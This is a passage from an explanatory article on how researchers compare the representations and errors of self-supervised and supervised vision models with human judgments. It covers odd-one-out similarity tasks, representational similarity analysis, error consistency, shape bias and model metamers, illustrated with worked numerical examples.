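4. Rank the pairs from most to least similar, once for the model and once for people, and correlate the two sets of ranks.

If pair $k$ has rank $r_k$ for people and $s_k$ for the model, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_k (r_k - \bar{r})(s_k - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (r_k - \bar{r})^2 \sum_k (s_k - \bar{s})^2}}.$$

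Suppose a model with only two units processes four pictures, of a dog, a wolf, a car and a truck. One unit is active for a green background and the other for a grey one, so pictures on green have the activations $(1, 0)$ and pictures on grey have $(0, 1)$. The distance between two pictures is 0 if their backgrounds match and 1.41 if they don't. The model has no information about animals or vehicles.

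The table compares this model with invented human judgments for two sets of pictures. In set A, the dog and wolf are on green and the car and truck on grey. In set B, the dog and car are on green and the wolf and truck on grey. Ranks are in brackets, and tied pairs share their average rank.

| Pair | People | Model, set A | Model, set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.2 (1.5) | 0 (1.5) | 1.41 (4.5) |
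| Car and truck | 0.2 (1.5) | 0 (1.5) | 1.41 (4.5) |
| Dog and car | 0.9 (4.5) | 1.41 (4.5) | 0 (1.5) |
| Wolf and truck | 0.9 (4.5) | 1.41 (4.5) | 0 (1.5) |
| Dog and truck | 0.9 (4.5) | 1.41 (4.5) | 1.41 (4.5) |
| Wolf and car | 0.9 (4.5) | 1.41 (4.5) | 1.41 (4.5) |

The average rank is 3.5, so the two closest pairs deviate from it by −2 and the other four by +1. For set A, the products of the deviations are 4, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 12. The denominator is also 12, so the correlation is 1. For set B, the products are −2 four times and 1 twice, which add up to −6. Dividing by 12 gives a correlation of −0.5.

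Only the backgrounds changed between the two sets; the model and the human judgments stayed the same. The perfect score for set A shows that background colour is enough to reproduce the human judgments of those four pictures, but it doesn't show that the model distinguishes animals from vehicles. If we photographed all four objects on both backgrounds and people still judged only the objects, treating two pictures of the same dog as identical, the correlation over the 28 pairs would be about −0.24. That score is a much fairer description of a model that detects only colour.

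### The odd-one-out task

The largest set of human similarity judgments comes from a simpler task. A person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two, which also identifies the most similar pair. The pictures come from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 objects. Researchers have gathered about 4.7 million of these *odd-one-out* choices, which is under half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets.

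The odd-one-out task has practical advantages over asking people to rate similarity from 1 to 10. It doesn't require a rating scale, which people may use differently, with one person's 7 being another's 5. The third picture also provides context. People pair a cat with a dog when the third picture is a candelabra, but if it were a wolf, some people would probably pair the dog with the wolf. Over many triplets, two objects count as similar if people tend to pair them whatever the third object is.

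A model can do the same task without any training on it. We calculate the similarity $S$ of each pair of representations, find the most similar pair, and take the remaining picture as the model's choice. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, also turn the similarities into probabilities. For pictures $a$, $b$ and $c$, the probability that $a$ is the odd one out is

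$$p(a) = \frac{\exp(S_{bc}/T)}{\exp(S_{ab}/T) + \exp(S_{ac}/T) + \exp(S_{bc}/T)},$$

where $T$ controls how random the choices are. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 for the cat and dog, 0.2 for the dog and candelabra, and 0.1 for the cat and candelabra. With $T = 0.2$, the probability that the candelabra is the odd one out is about 93%.

Random guessing matches the human choice a third of the time, and no model can match it every time because people disagree. For example, knife, table and candelabra have no obvious odd one out. To estimate the noise ceiling, the best score a model could achieve, researchers had 30 people judge the same 1,000 triplets, then predicted each person's choice from the majority of the other 29. These predictions were right 67.8% of the time. A model that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing and the noise ceiling.

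"Human agreement" can also refer to a number lower than this ceiling. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) defines *human consensus* as the probability that two randomly chosen people give the same answer. If 80% of people choose one picture and 10% choose each of the other two, that probability is $0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.66$. A model that always picks the most popular answer would agree with a random person 80% of the time, so it can exceed human consensus without capturing anything about similarity that people miss.

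### Unfitted scores

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023), the first large comparison of vision models on this task, predates most current models. It used an earlier release of the THINGS data, with 1.46 million judgments and a noise ceiling of 67.2%. The table gives some of the scores from its 2022 preprint. The first four models share one network design, ResNet-50, with the supervised model in the fifth row. A *fitted* score is a model's score after its representations have been adjusted to predict human choices.

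| Model | Learned from | Unfitted | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | Unlabelled images | 47.9% | 55.9% |
| SimCLR | Unlabelled images | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| BarlowTwins | Unlabelled images | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| SwAV | Unlabelled images | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 51.0% | 56.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 38.3% | 50.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images with text | 46.7% | 60.6% |
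| ViT-G/14 | About 3 billion labelled images | 53.9% | 61.2% |

All of the unfitted models did better than guessing and fell well short of the ceiling. The supervised ResNet-50 beat the label-free models of the same design, but it beat MoCo-v2 by only about three points. Changing the loss function made a bigger difference, with supervised versions of ResNet-50 scoring from 45.8% to 52.8%. The supervised ViT-B/16 did worse than all four label-free models in the table. The comparison slightly favoured supervised models, since the team reported the better of two layers for those and used a single layer for the self-supervised ones.

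Models' scores on the odd-one-out task, which compares their choices with people's, barely correlated with their ImageNet accuracy (correlation 0.099). Among the label-free models, SwAV scored about five points higher than SimCLR on ImageNet but five points lower on the odd-one-out task. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 learn to push different photographs apart as well as to match crops of the same one, and the researchers suggest that this contrast brings the models' similarities closer to ours. Whatever the reason, a probe can recover human categories well from a model that relates those categories to each other quite differently from how people do.

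A single score also hides large differences between kinds of object. The team sorted the triplets by the property that seemed to explain the human choice. Models generally did well on properties related to food or animals and poorly on those related to sport or royalty. This makes sense if the models rely mostly on appearance, because a tennis racket looks nothing like a football.

Things that people use together also tend to appear in the same photographs, so a label-free model could learn some of these associations from the pictures alone. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) tests this in the *projection head*, a few extra layers at the end of a self-supervised network. How often two objects appear together in photographs has a rank correlation of 0.374 with how similar people judge them to be. In every model tested, at least one layer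 of the head matched human judgments better than the last layer before the head did, and the layers that best encoded co-occurrence tended to match human judgments best. The 2023 comparison used the representation just before the head, so it may have underestimated how well label-free models match human judgments.

It's unclear how much credit a model should get for this kind of match, because a similarity score doesn't separate human-like associations from other effects of co-occurrence. People may also learn partly from co-occurrence that a racket goes with a ball, in which case the model has learned a human association in a human way. But the same process led SimCLR to group fish by the anglers holding them.

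### Coarse and fine distinctions

Most triplets in THINGS contain three quite different objects, so they are a weak test of whether a model separates two breeds of dog the way people do. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected a new set of odd-one-out judgments, called Levels, for *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025. Its coarse triplets compare broadly different categories, its fine triplets require subtle distinctions within one category, and its boundary triplets test whether a model puts the border of a category where people do.

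On coarse triplets, DINOv2, which was trained without labels, did best of the original models. It matched the human choice 57.4% of the time, compared with 61.9% agreement between people. ViT-B, which was trained on labels, scored lowest at 36.1%, barely better than guessing. In the 2023 comparison, by contrast, the supervised ResNet-50 scored higher than its label-free relatives. Training a classifier on a thousand categories rewards it for telling them apart, but not for placing lizards nearer to dogs than to cabbages. ViT-B placed pictures of lizards close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. Training on coarser labels might change this.

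The original DINO from 2021 did best on fine triplets, with 62.9% against a noise ceiling of 65.9%. DINOv2 was second at 57.7%, although it was closer than DINO to human judgments on coarse triplets. On boundary triplets, supervised models and those trained to match images with text scored between 82.0% and 93.7%, against a ceiling of 89.2%, and the other types did worse. Which of these models is most human-like therefore depends on the level of similarity. Coarse similarity may be the most useful level to measure, since *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports that it correlates strongly with how interpretable people find a model's features.

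Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues also recorded how long people took to answer. A human-like model should be more uncertain about triplets that people find hard, because the three pairs should be nearly equal in similarity. For the original models, the correlation between response time and the model's uncertainty was weak or absent on coarse triplets (−0.014 to 0.184) and higher on boundary triplets (0.208 to 0.432). So even when a model and a person choose the same picture, they often differ in how close the choice is.

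### The properties behind a match

In the four-picture example, colour and kind of object could both explain a perfect score. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, developed a way to separate such explanations on real data. They treated VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, as a participant and recorded its choices on 20 million triplets. They then described each object by a short list of non-negative numbers, one per dimension, that together predict the choices. They did the same for the human data, and found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

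Two raters looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension and judged whether the dimension was mainly visual (such as "round" or "green"), mainly semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people. VGG-16 and four other networks had many more visual and mixed dimensions than people did. VGG-16 still had one of the higher unfitted scores in the 2023 comparison, 52.1%, so a network can predict human choices relatively well while relying on quite different properties.

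The raters had to decide from pictures what a dimension meant, which reintroduces human categories. They could have missed a semantic pattern in the network that people don't share. The team found a similar visual bias when it replaced the raters with a computer model of word meaning, but that model learned from human language and would probably have missed such a pattern too. VGG-16 learned from labels, so the result doesn't show whether DINO has the same bias, but the method would work on any vision model.

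### More than one human similarity

All of these scores assume that the similarity people see between two objects is the same in every context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) used judgments that people made while also looking at a context picture. One triplet showed a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. When the context picture was a deer, people picked the canoe as the odd one out, presumably because the deer drew attention to animals. A model that ignored the context picked the dog, leaving two vehicles.

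The effect is easy to reproduce with two numbers per picture, one for "animal" and one for "vehicle". Let the dog be $(1, 0)$, the canoe $(0, 1)$ and the horse and cart $(0.71, 0.71)$. If both numbers count equally, the horse and cart has a similarity of 0.71 to each of the others, and the triplet is a tie. If the deer doubles the weight on "animal", the similarity to the dog rises to 1.42 and the canoe becomes the odd one out. Born and colleagues trained a small network to choose such weights from the context picture, using

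$$s_{ij|c} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{\top} \mathbf{A}_c \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_j,$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_j$ are adjusted representations of two pictures and the matrix $\mathbf{A}_c$ depends on the context $c$. This improved accuracy by up to 15% over a version without context. It helped for DINOv2 as well as for a supervised model and one trained on images with text.

The improvement shows that part of the gap between models and people comes from treating human similarity as fixed. It isn't evidence that DINOv2 shifts its similarities with context by itself, because the method learns its weights from human choices. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* makes the standard explicit by collecting judgments about a stated aspect. In its example of a video, overall similarity between the frames depends mostly on things like the camera angle and the sunshine, but someone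 might care only about the position of a cup's handle. A label-free model that grouped the frames by camera angle would match people's judgments of overall similarity but not their judgments of the handle's position.

### Fitting the model to people

The fitted scores in the 2023 comparison come from a different procedure. Let $\mathbf{X}$ be a table with one row of activations per picture. Instead of calculating similarities from $\mathbf{X}$ directly, researchers multiply it by a matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and use

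$$\mathbf{S} = (\mathbf{X}\mathbf{W})(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{W})^{\top}.$$

The matrix $\mathbf{W}$ is a linear transformation that can stretch some directions in the representation space, shrink others and mix them together. For a model with 768 activations, it has 589,824 adjustable entries. Researchers adjust $\mathbf{W}$ until the resulting similarities predict human choices as well as possible, with a penalty on large or unnecessary changes. They then test it on triplets of objects not used in the fitting.

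We can add a third, weak unit to our colour model, with an activation of 0.1 for animals and 0 for vehicles. On set B, where the dog shares a background with the car, the new model's rank correlation with human judgments is 0. A transformation that deletes the two colour units raises the correlation to 1, because only the third unit remains. The original model can't improve this way because it has only the colour units, and no transformation can add information about animals.

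A fitted score therefore measures much the same thing as a linear probe. It shows how well a simple readout can recover human similarities from the representations, but not whether the model's own similarities are human-like. In our example, the model contained the information about animals, but the decision to use it and ignore the backgrounds came entirely from people. Human judgments were already the standard of comparison, one of the four points at which human categories can enter a test, and fitting also uses them to change the model's similarities before the comparison.

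Fitting also changed the ranking. SimCLR was nearly four points behind the supervised ResNet-50 before fitting and level with it afterwards. Models that had learned from text, or from billions of labelled images, scored higher, at between 60% and 61.5%. Transformations learned on THINGS also improved the match with two other collections of human judgments, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen, so $\mathbf{W}$ doesn't just memorise particular objects. It seems to capture something general about which differences people consider important, but an unfitted test would have to find that human structure in the model itself.

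Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues went further and used fitting to build better models. They fitted one large model to THINGS, used it to produce a huge number of artificial judgments about ImageNet pictures, and retrained other models on those judgments. The retrained models scored between 65.7% and 68.6% on coarse triplets, above the 61.9% agreement between people. Like human consensus, a model can exceed that agreement by matching the majority answer. The retrained DINOv2 is no longer label-free, so its score of 68.6% isn't evidence about the concepts that form without human judgments.

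### Recovering the right model

A more serious problem with fitting is that the model with the best score may not be the one most like people. Avitan and Golan tested this with simulated data, for which they knew the right answer. They first fitted each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments. They then used one of the fitted models to generate artificial choices, with about as much disagreement as there is between people, and fitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch. If the method works, the model that generated the choices should score highest.

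With a few thousand training triplets, the model that had produced the choices scored best in fewer than 20% of the simulations, compared with 5% expected by chance. The figure was still below 50% at 100,000 triplets, and it levelled off below 80% even with 4.2 million, about as many as in the whole THINGS dataset. Giving every model the same number of adjustable entries didn't help. One version of CLIP was regularly misidentified as the source of other models' choices, so the mistakes were not random.

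The most relevant result for label-free models comes from a larger set of 30 models, which Avitan and Golan divided into supervised, unsupervised and image-text models. The method only had to identify the right type, and it succeeded 73.7% of the time. Even if human choices came from something like a label-free network, this kind of test could easily attribute them to a network trained on labels or text. Real human choices are even harder to attribute, because none of the candidate models is a human brain.

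Avitan and Golan attribute the errors partly to how much fitting changes a model. Models whose original similarities were far from the human ones changed a great deal, and other models then often predicted their artificial choices better than they did themselves. Fitting makes different models look alike because it moves them all closer to the human similarities. Less flexible fitting made it easier to identify which model had produced the choices, but lowered the models' accuracy on the real human data. On those data, several models with the most flexible fit came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others.

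### Simple features count for more

Unfitted scores can also mislead, because they depend on how strongly a model represents each property, which can have little to do with how well the model computes it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed this with networks that had two equally important tasks. The input was a list of zeros and ones. The easy task was to report one particular entry, and the hard one was to report whether the sum of four other entries was odd.

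The networks learned to do both the easy and the hard job perfectly on new inputs. Yet the easy property accounted for far more of the variation in the layer just before the output than the hard one did. Plotted along their two main directions, the representations formed two clusters defined entirely by the easy property. Training on the hard job first narrowed the gap between the two properties but didn't close it. Changing the weak signal for the hard property still reversed the network's answer on the hard job, without changing its answer on the easy one.

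This can make RSA results badly misleading. Two networks that each performed two hard tasks looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that performed only easy tasks. With our pictures, a model could distinguish animals from vehicles as reliably as green from grey and still score poorly, because colour produces larger differences in its activations. A low unfitted score is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a human concept, and a high score might only mean that people and the model both represent the simple properties.

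The bias has exceptions. Networks without shortcut connections between layers represented the colour of objects most strongly, as expected, but ResNets trained on pictures of single objects favoured shape, even though they learned colour faster. In pictures with three objects, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape. With some combinations of training settings, networks slightly favoured the hard property in the simple task. These networks also had explicit targets for every property, whereas nobody knows the full list of properties that DINO computes. We therefore can't simply correct DINO's similarity scores for this bias.

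Lampinen and colleagues' results are also the best argument for fitting. If a model computes "animal" well but represents it weakly, a transformation that strengthens it reveals something true about the model. Avitan and Golan accept that some flexibility is reasonable, because even a network that works much as people do is unlikely to weight every property exactly as they do. Both scores are useful, as long as readers don't take a fitted score as evidence of how the model itself weights properties, or a low unfitted score as proof that the model lacks the information.

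### Making the comparison harder to pass

The most direct improvement is to choose pictures for which different explanations predict different answers. Set B does this on a small scale by separating background from object. Avitan and Golan recommend selecting pictures on which the candidate models disagree, since triplets with an obvious answer can't be used to distinguish the models.

Reporting several measures also helps, because the choice can change the result. For the model with a weak animal unit, the rank correlation on set B was 0, but an ordinary correlation of the same distances is about −0.5. They differ because ranking gives a tiny difference the same importance as a large one. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, found similar effects in simulations where they knew which of two sets of features had produced the responses. The measure of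 distance, the type of correlation and how the features produced the responses all affected whether RSA or regression identified the right set more often. Reweighting the features raised the scores of both the right and wrong sets, but did not consistently make it easier to choose between them.

A model-recovery check like Avitan and Golan's can show in advance whether a planned experiment could answer its question. Before claiming that a label-free model is closer to people than a supervised one, a team could generate artificial choices from each model and see how often its analysis correctly identifies which model produced them. An untrained baseline is also useful, because some of the agreement on simple properties may not come from training. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe could read the easy property from a network with random weights at least 98% of the time.

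Even with these changes, people still choose the items. THINGS consists of concrete objects that have an English noun and are easy to recognise at the centre of a photograph, so few of its pictures would reveal a grouping by, say, a texture shared by many kinds of object. RSA is much less limited in the groupings it can detect, since any grouping can affect the similarities, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Nobody has to name the groupings either, until someone tries to explain a score. But RSA compares the model only with human judgments, so a consistent but unfamiliar way of grouping pictures lowers the score in the same way as noise.

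RSA can also compare two label-free models with each other, without any human standard. This bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis, since models that converge on one set of concepts should presumably arrange the same pictures in similar ways. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found that models trained with different objectives had quite dissimilar structures, and became much more alike only after retraining on human-like judgments. This is some evidence against the unique version of the hypothesis, but not strong evidence, because Lampinen and colleagues' networks looked dissimilar even when they did the same jobs equally well.

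## Behavioural comparisons with people

A model can arrange pictures much as people do and still make different mistakes. To compare mistakes, researchers give people and models the same task, such as naming the animal in a distorted photograph. If both fail on the same pictures, they probably depend on similar visual properties. But a label-free model such as DINO doesn't name anything, so most tests add a classifier trained on human labels, and the answers then depend on both the model and the classifier.

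### What a labelled readout adds

This classifier, or *readout*, is usually linear and works like a probe, but researchers treat each of its answers, including the wrong ones, as the model's own behaviour. That is a stronger claim than saying a probe can extract certain information from the model, because the labels don't determine how the readout will classify unusual pictures.

Suppose a model has one unit for shape and one for surface texture. Photographs of cats give the activations $(1, 2)$ and photographs of elephants give $(-1, -2)$, so the texture unit differs more between the two animals. A readout outputs "cat" if a weighted sum of the two units is positive, and any two positive weights sort these photographs perfectly. The smallest weights that give +1 for cats and −1 for elephants are 0.2 and 0.4. A picture of a cat with an elephant's skin gives the activations $(1, -2)$. With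 these weights the sum is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, so the readout outputs "elephant". Weights of 1 and 0 would also sort the photographs perfectly, but the readout would then output "cat" for this picture.

The answer "elephant" partly reflects the model, whose representations vary more with texture than with shape. But it also depends on the labelled photographs used to fit the readout. If they had included cats with odd textures, the readout would have put less weight on texture.

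If pictures of a dog and a wolf produce identical activations, every readout will give them the same name. A linear readout can also miss distinctions that are present in the activations but depend on a combination of features, as linear probes for black and white discs did in Othello-GPT. Mistakes that persist across many different readouts are therefore better evidence about the model than mistakes made with only one.

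### Measuring shared mistakes

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will agree on most pictures even if they have nothing in common. *Error consistency* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

Agreement here means both observers are right or both are wrong. For our two observers, the agreement expected by chance is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. If they agree on 74% of the pictures, then $\kappa = 0.06 / 0.32$, or about 0.19. A score of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means their failures overlap no more than expected by chance.

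If two observers each make 20 mistakes on 100 pictures, they would share 4 by chance on average. An agreement of 74% means they share 7. Two unrelated observers would share 7 or more about 6% of the time, so a score of 0.19 on 100 pictures is only weak evidence that their mistakes are related. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that earlier work reported these scores without confidence intervals. With intervals added, they still found a general difference between people and machines, but many of the reported differences between vision models were not statistically significant.

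The measure also ignores which wrong answer each observer gave. If a person calls a blurred dog a bear and the model calls it a clock, that counts as agreement. A model much more accurate than people also can't get a high score. If people are right 72% of the time and a model 95%, they must disagree on at least 23% of the pictures, which limits $\kappa$ to about 0.24. A perfect model would score 0 however human-like its concepts were, because it would make no mistakes to compare with people's.

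### Self-supervised networks in 2020

The first large comparison of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) tested eight self-supervised networks, including three sizes of SimCLR, and 24 supervised ones. They compared the networks with people on 15 datasets, using about 130,000 human trials. Twelve datasets contained images altered by distortions such as noise, rotation or low contrast. The other three contained edge drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

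Apart from SimCLR, the self-supervised networks did about as badly on distorted pictures as the supervised ones. SimCLR did much better on pictures with added noise, low contrast or no coarse detail. As the noise increased, people spread their errors fairly evenly over the categories, while each network, including SimCLR, increasingly gave a single answer. This was "knife" for a supervised ResNet-50 and "clock" for the largest SimCLR and two other self-supervised networks.

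On the edge drawings, silhouettes and conflicting pictures, the average consistency between people's mistakes was 0.32. The networks' mistakes were much more consistent with each other than with people's. Self-supervised networks shared as many mistakes with supervised networks as networks within either group shared with each other. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the two ways of training lead to very similar strategies.

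Most of the self-supervised networks also had the strong texture bias seen in supervised ones. SimCLR relied on texture for 58% to 61% of the pictures it classified by either shape or texture, about as often as the supervised Inception-V3, whereas people nearly always rely on shape.

It's hard to tell how much of this came from the readouts. For five of the eight self-supervised networks, the team trained a linear classifier on ImageNet's labels, which the supervised networks had also learned from. Shared photographs and labels could produce shared mistakes even if the representations differed. The answer "clock" may also be partly an artefact of the readout. If heavy noise moves every picture into one region of the representation space, the readout will give them all the same name. But if the pictures still differ in directions the readout ignores, the model has kept information that its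 answers don't show. Fitting several readouts to each frozen network, with different labelled pictures, would show which findings depend on the readout.

### Blur and the remaining gap

Some of the gap between people and models had little to do with concepts. In the human experiments, each picture appeared for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise. The eye blurs fine detail, and people are especially insensitive to it at such short exposures. The models received the pictures with that detail intact. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test pictures before giving them to a large CLIP model, without retraining it.

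| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen, an image generator | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

(Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture.)

Blurring closed more than half of the gap in error consistency and all of the gap in shape bias. This result also suggests a simpler explanation for Imagen's good score than its training as a generator, which other researchers had proposed. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail much as blurring does. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the pictures for CLIP, its score rose to 0.35.

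A behavioural score can therefore change a lot while the model's weights, and presumably any concepts it has, stay the same. The texture bias measured in 2020 may have exaggerated how much the networks' categories differed from people's, but a shape bias of 0.96 after blurring doesn't show that a model has acquired a human concept of shape. Shape bias is also easy to inflate, because it excludes every picture for which the model's answer matched neither the shape nor the texture. A model could follow the shape in nine pictures, follow the texture in one, get 1,190 others wrong, and still score 0.90.

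The models in this comparison learned from labels or text. For newer label-free models, the evidence is mostly about shape bias. *Enhancing 2D Representation Learning with a 3D Prior* (2024) reports that DINOv2's shape bias rose after further training that involved reconstructing objects in three dimensions. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a training schedule that imitates how a child's eyesight develops, including the early blur. A network trained this way had a shape bias of 0.90, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary network and about 0.88 for children aged four to six. It also scored higher than every self-supervised model in the paper's comparison.

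A self-supervised network that followed such a schedule showed the same pattern. The lack of labels therefore did not cause the texture bias in label-free models. The training images and the distortions applied to them seem to matter more, as Geirhos and colleagues had suspected from earlier work on supervised and self-supervised networks.

### A smaller readout

Another way to limit the readout's influence is to give it very few labels. *Exploring internal representations of self-supervised networks* (2025) does this with *few-shot learning* (learning a new category from a handful of examples). The team trained SimCLR on small photographs from 50 categories, without the labels. For each of several new categories, they then averaged the representations of 10 examples to get a *prototype*. The readout assigned each test picture to the nearest prototype. It had no weights to fit, so it could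 ignore the background or emphasise shape only if the averaged representations already did.

SimCLR separated most pairs of new categories in this way, with an average accuracy of 89% at its best layer. A supervised network of the same design reached about 90%. The team then compared the networks' confusions among 10 other categories with those of 2,750 people. The rank correlation was between 0.8 and 0.9 for SimCLR, depending on the layer, and between 0.7 and 0.9 for the supervised network.

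These numbers measure something coarser than the findings from 2020, which may explain why the two seem to conflict. They compare how often one category is mistaken for another, averaged over many pictures, whereas error consistency compares individual pictures. The 10 categories are six animals and four kinds of vehicle. If people always confused categories within a group more often than across groups, a model that confused animals equally with other animals and vehicles equally with other vehicles, but never mixed the two groups, would have a rank correlation with them of about 0.86. Yet that model couldn't tell that cats are more like dogs than like frogs. According to the paper, the resemblance lies mainly at the centre and the four corners of the confusion table, which hold the confusions among animals and among vehicles.

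Twenty untrained networks with random weights also had high correlations, roughly 0.5 to 0.65, so a good part of the match comes from the network's design and the pictures. Training still improved the match, particularly in the deeper layers, where the random networks did worse and the trained ones better.

A related test grouped 50 new categories by how often SimCLR confused them. The groups resembled the broader categories people had defined, such as large carnivores, and rarely mixed natural things with artefacts. But the team set the number of groups to 10 to match the human scheme. With SimSiam, another self-supervised method, the groups matched the human categories considerably less well in the deeper layers, so the result doesn't hold for label-free training in general.

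### Children and networks on the same task

Adults have already learned thousands of named categories, so a fairer comparison might use categories that are new to both people and models. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught invented categories such as "modi" to 24 children aged five to seven and to a neural network. Each category was defined by size, shape or surface pattern. The children and the network saw six pairs of objects, with labels for one, three or all six pairs, and then had to identify which new objects belonged to the category.

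Qiu and Leong also varied the *alignment* of the pairs. In a high-alignment pair of a modi and a non-modi, the objects differed only in the feature that distinguished modis. In a low-alignment pair, they also differed in other ways, which made it harder to see what a modi was. The table gives the proportion correct for the smallest and largest number of labels.

| Defining feature | Alignment | Children, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Network, 1 label | Network, 6 labels |
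|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | High | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Size | Low | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shape | High | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Shape | Low | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pattern | High | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Pattern | Low | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

Children found size hardest and shape easy, while the network did best on size and worst on shape. Low alignment reduced the children's scores by about 20 percentage points overall. In the network, it mainly stopped extra labels from helping with shape. Extra labels had no reliable effect on the children's scores after controlling for alignment and feature.

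The pattern across conditions is much more informative than the overall averages or the result from any one condition. Averaged over all 18 conditions, including those with three labels, the children scored 84% and the network 81%, so the two appear to learn categories about equally well. However, there was near-perfect agreement on size with three labels and high alignment (0.88 and 0.90), and an enormous gap on shape with a single label.

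Even so, this isn't a test of a label-free model, because the network received a signal for unlabelled pairs indicating whether the two objects belonged to the same category. The children received no such signal. The children's score also counts only the members they identified out of six, while the network's covers members and non-members, so the two scores measure slightly different things. The design would work well with a frozen DINO model and a prototype readout, though the readout would still have to learn from the few labels.

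### Model metamers

Researchers can look for pictures that a model doesn't distinguish, instead of asking what it calls them. Two physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart are called *metamers*. For people, a yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light are metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to vision and hearing models in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. The work comes from McDermott's laboratory at MIT and includes the noise-like images mentioned earlier.

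To make a metamer of a dog photograph $x$, the team chose a stage of the network and recorded its activations $f(x)$. They started from random noise $x'$ and repeatedly adjusted the pixels, leaving the network's weights alone, to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}.$$

A metamer is an image generated to produce nearly the same activations in a network as an original picture. Researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than those of two random pictures match each other. People then chose which of 16 categories the metamer belonged to. If the network discards only differences that don't matter to people, such as a dog's exact position, the metamer of a dog picture should still look like a dog.

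This largely avoids the readout problem. In a network that processes a picture stage by stage, two inputs that match at one stage also match at every later stage, so any readout from those stages must give both the same answer. The team trained readouts on the self-supervised models only as an extra check that the answer stayed the same.

People easily recognised metamers from early stages. Those from late stages mostly looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell to near chance, which is one in 16. This happened with ten supervised vision models and four self-supervised ones (SimCLR, MoCo-v2, BYOL and IPCL). Some of the self-supervised models had more recognisable metamers than their supervised counterparts at intermediate stages, but not at the final stage. Networks trained to rely less on texture did no better than ordinary ones, so this failure is distinct from texture bias.

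Training on pictures altered specifically to fool the network, known as *adversarial training*, did make the metamers much more recognisable to people, though still less so than natural pictures. Feather and colleagues also found that other networks mostly failed to recognise the metamers that people failed to recognise. Each network therefore seems to have its own blind spots, rather than sharing them with other networks.

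### How the search affects the metamers

We should expect a network to have strange metamers. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a stage has 768 activations, there are at least 149,760 independent ways to change the picture slightly while leaving those activations almost the same. Most of these changes make the picture less like anything a camera would record, and training gives the network no reason to respond to them. The pictures that produce almost the same activations also include the original photograph and perhaps many other pictures of dogs, and the search method determines which one is found. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of count, comparing numbers of inputs and activations, for networks that process graphs.

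When Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth pictures to the search, people recognised more of an ordinary network's metamers, although the scores stayed below those of an adversarially trained network. Two later studies, both with supervised networks, found larger effects.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, searched for pictures that match the activations of several networks at once by switching between networks every few steps. With four convolutional networks, the late-stage metamers became natural-looking and recognisable. A picture that matches all four networks is also, at least approximately, a metamer for each one, so each network must have recognisable metamers that a search on that network alone tends to miss. The method did not work for ordinary transformers. The team judged recognisability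 with other networks and image-quality measures instead of human participants, so people might disagree.

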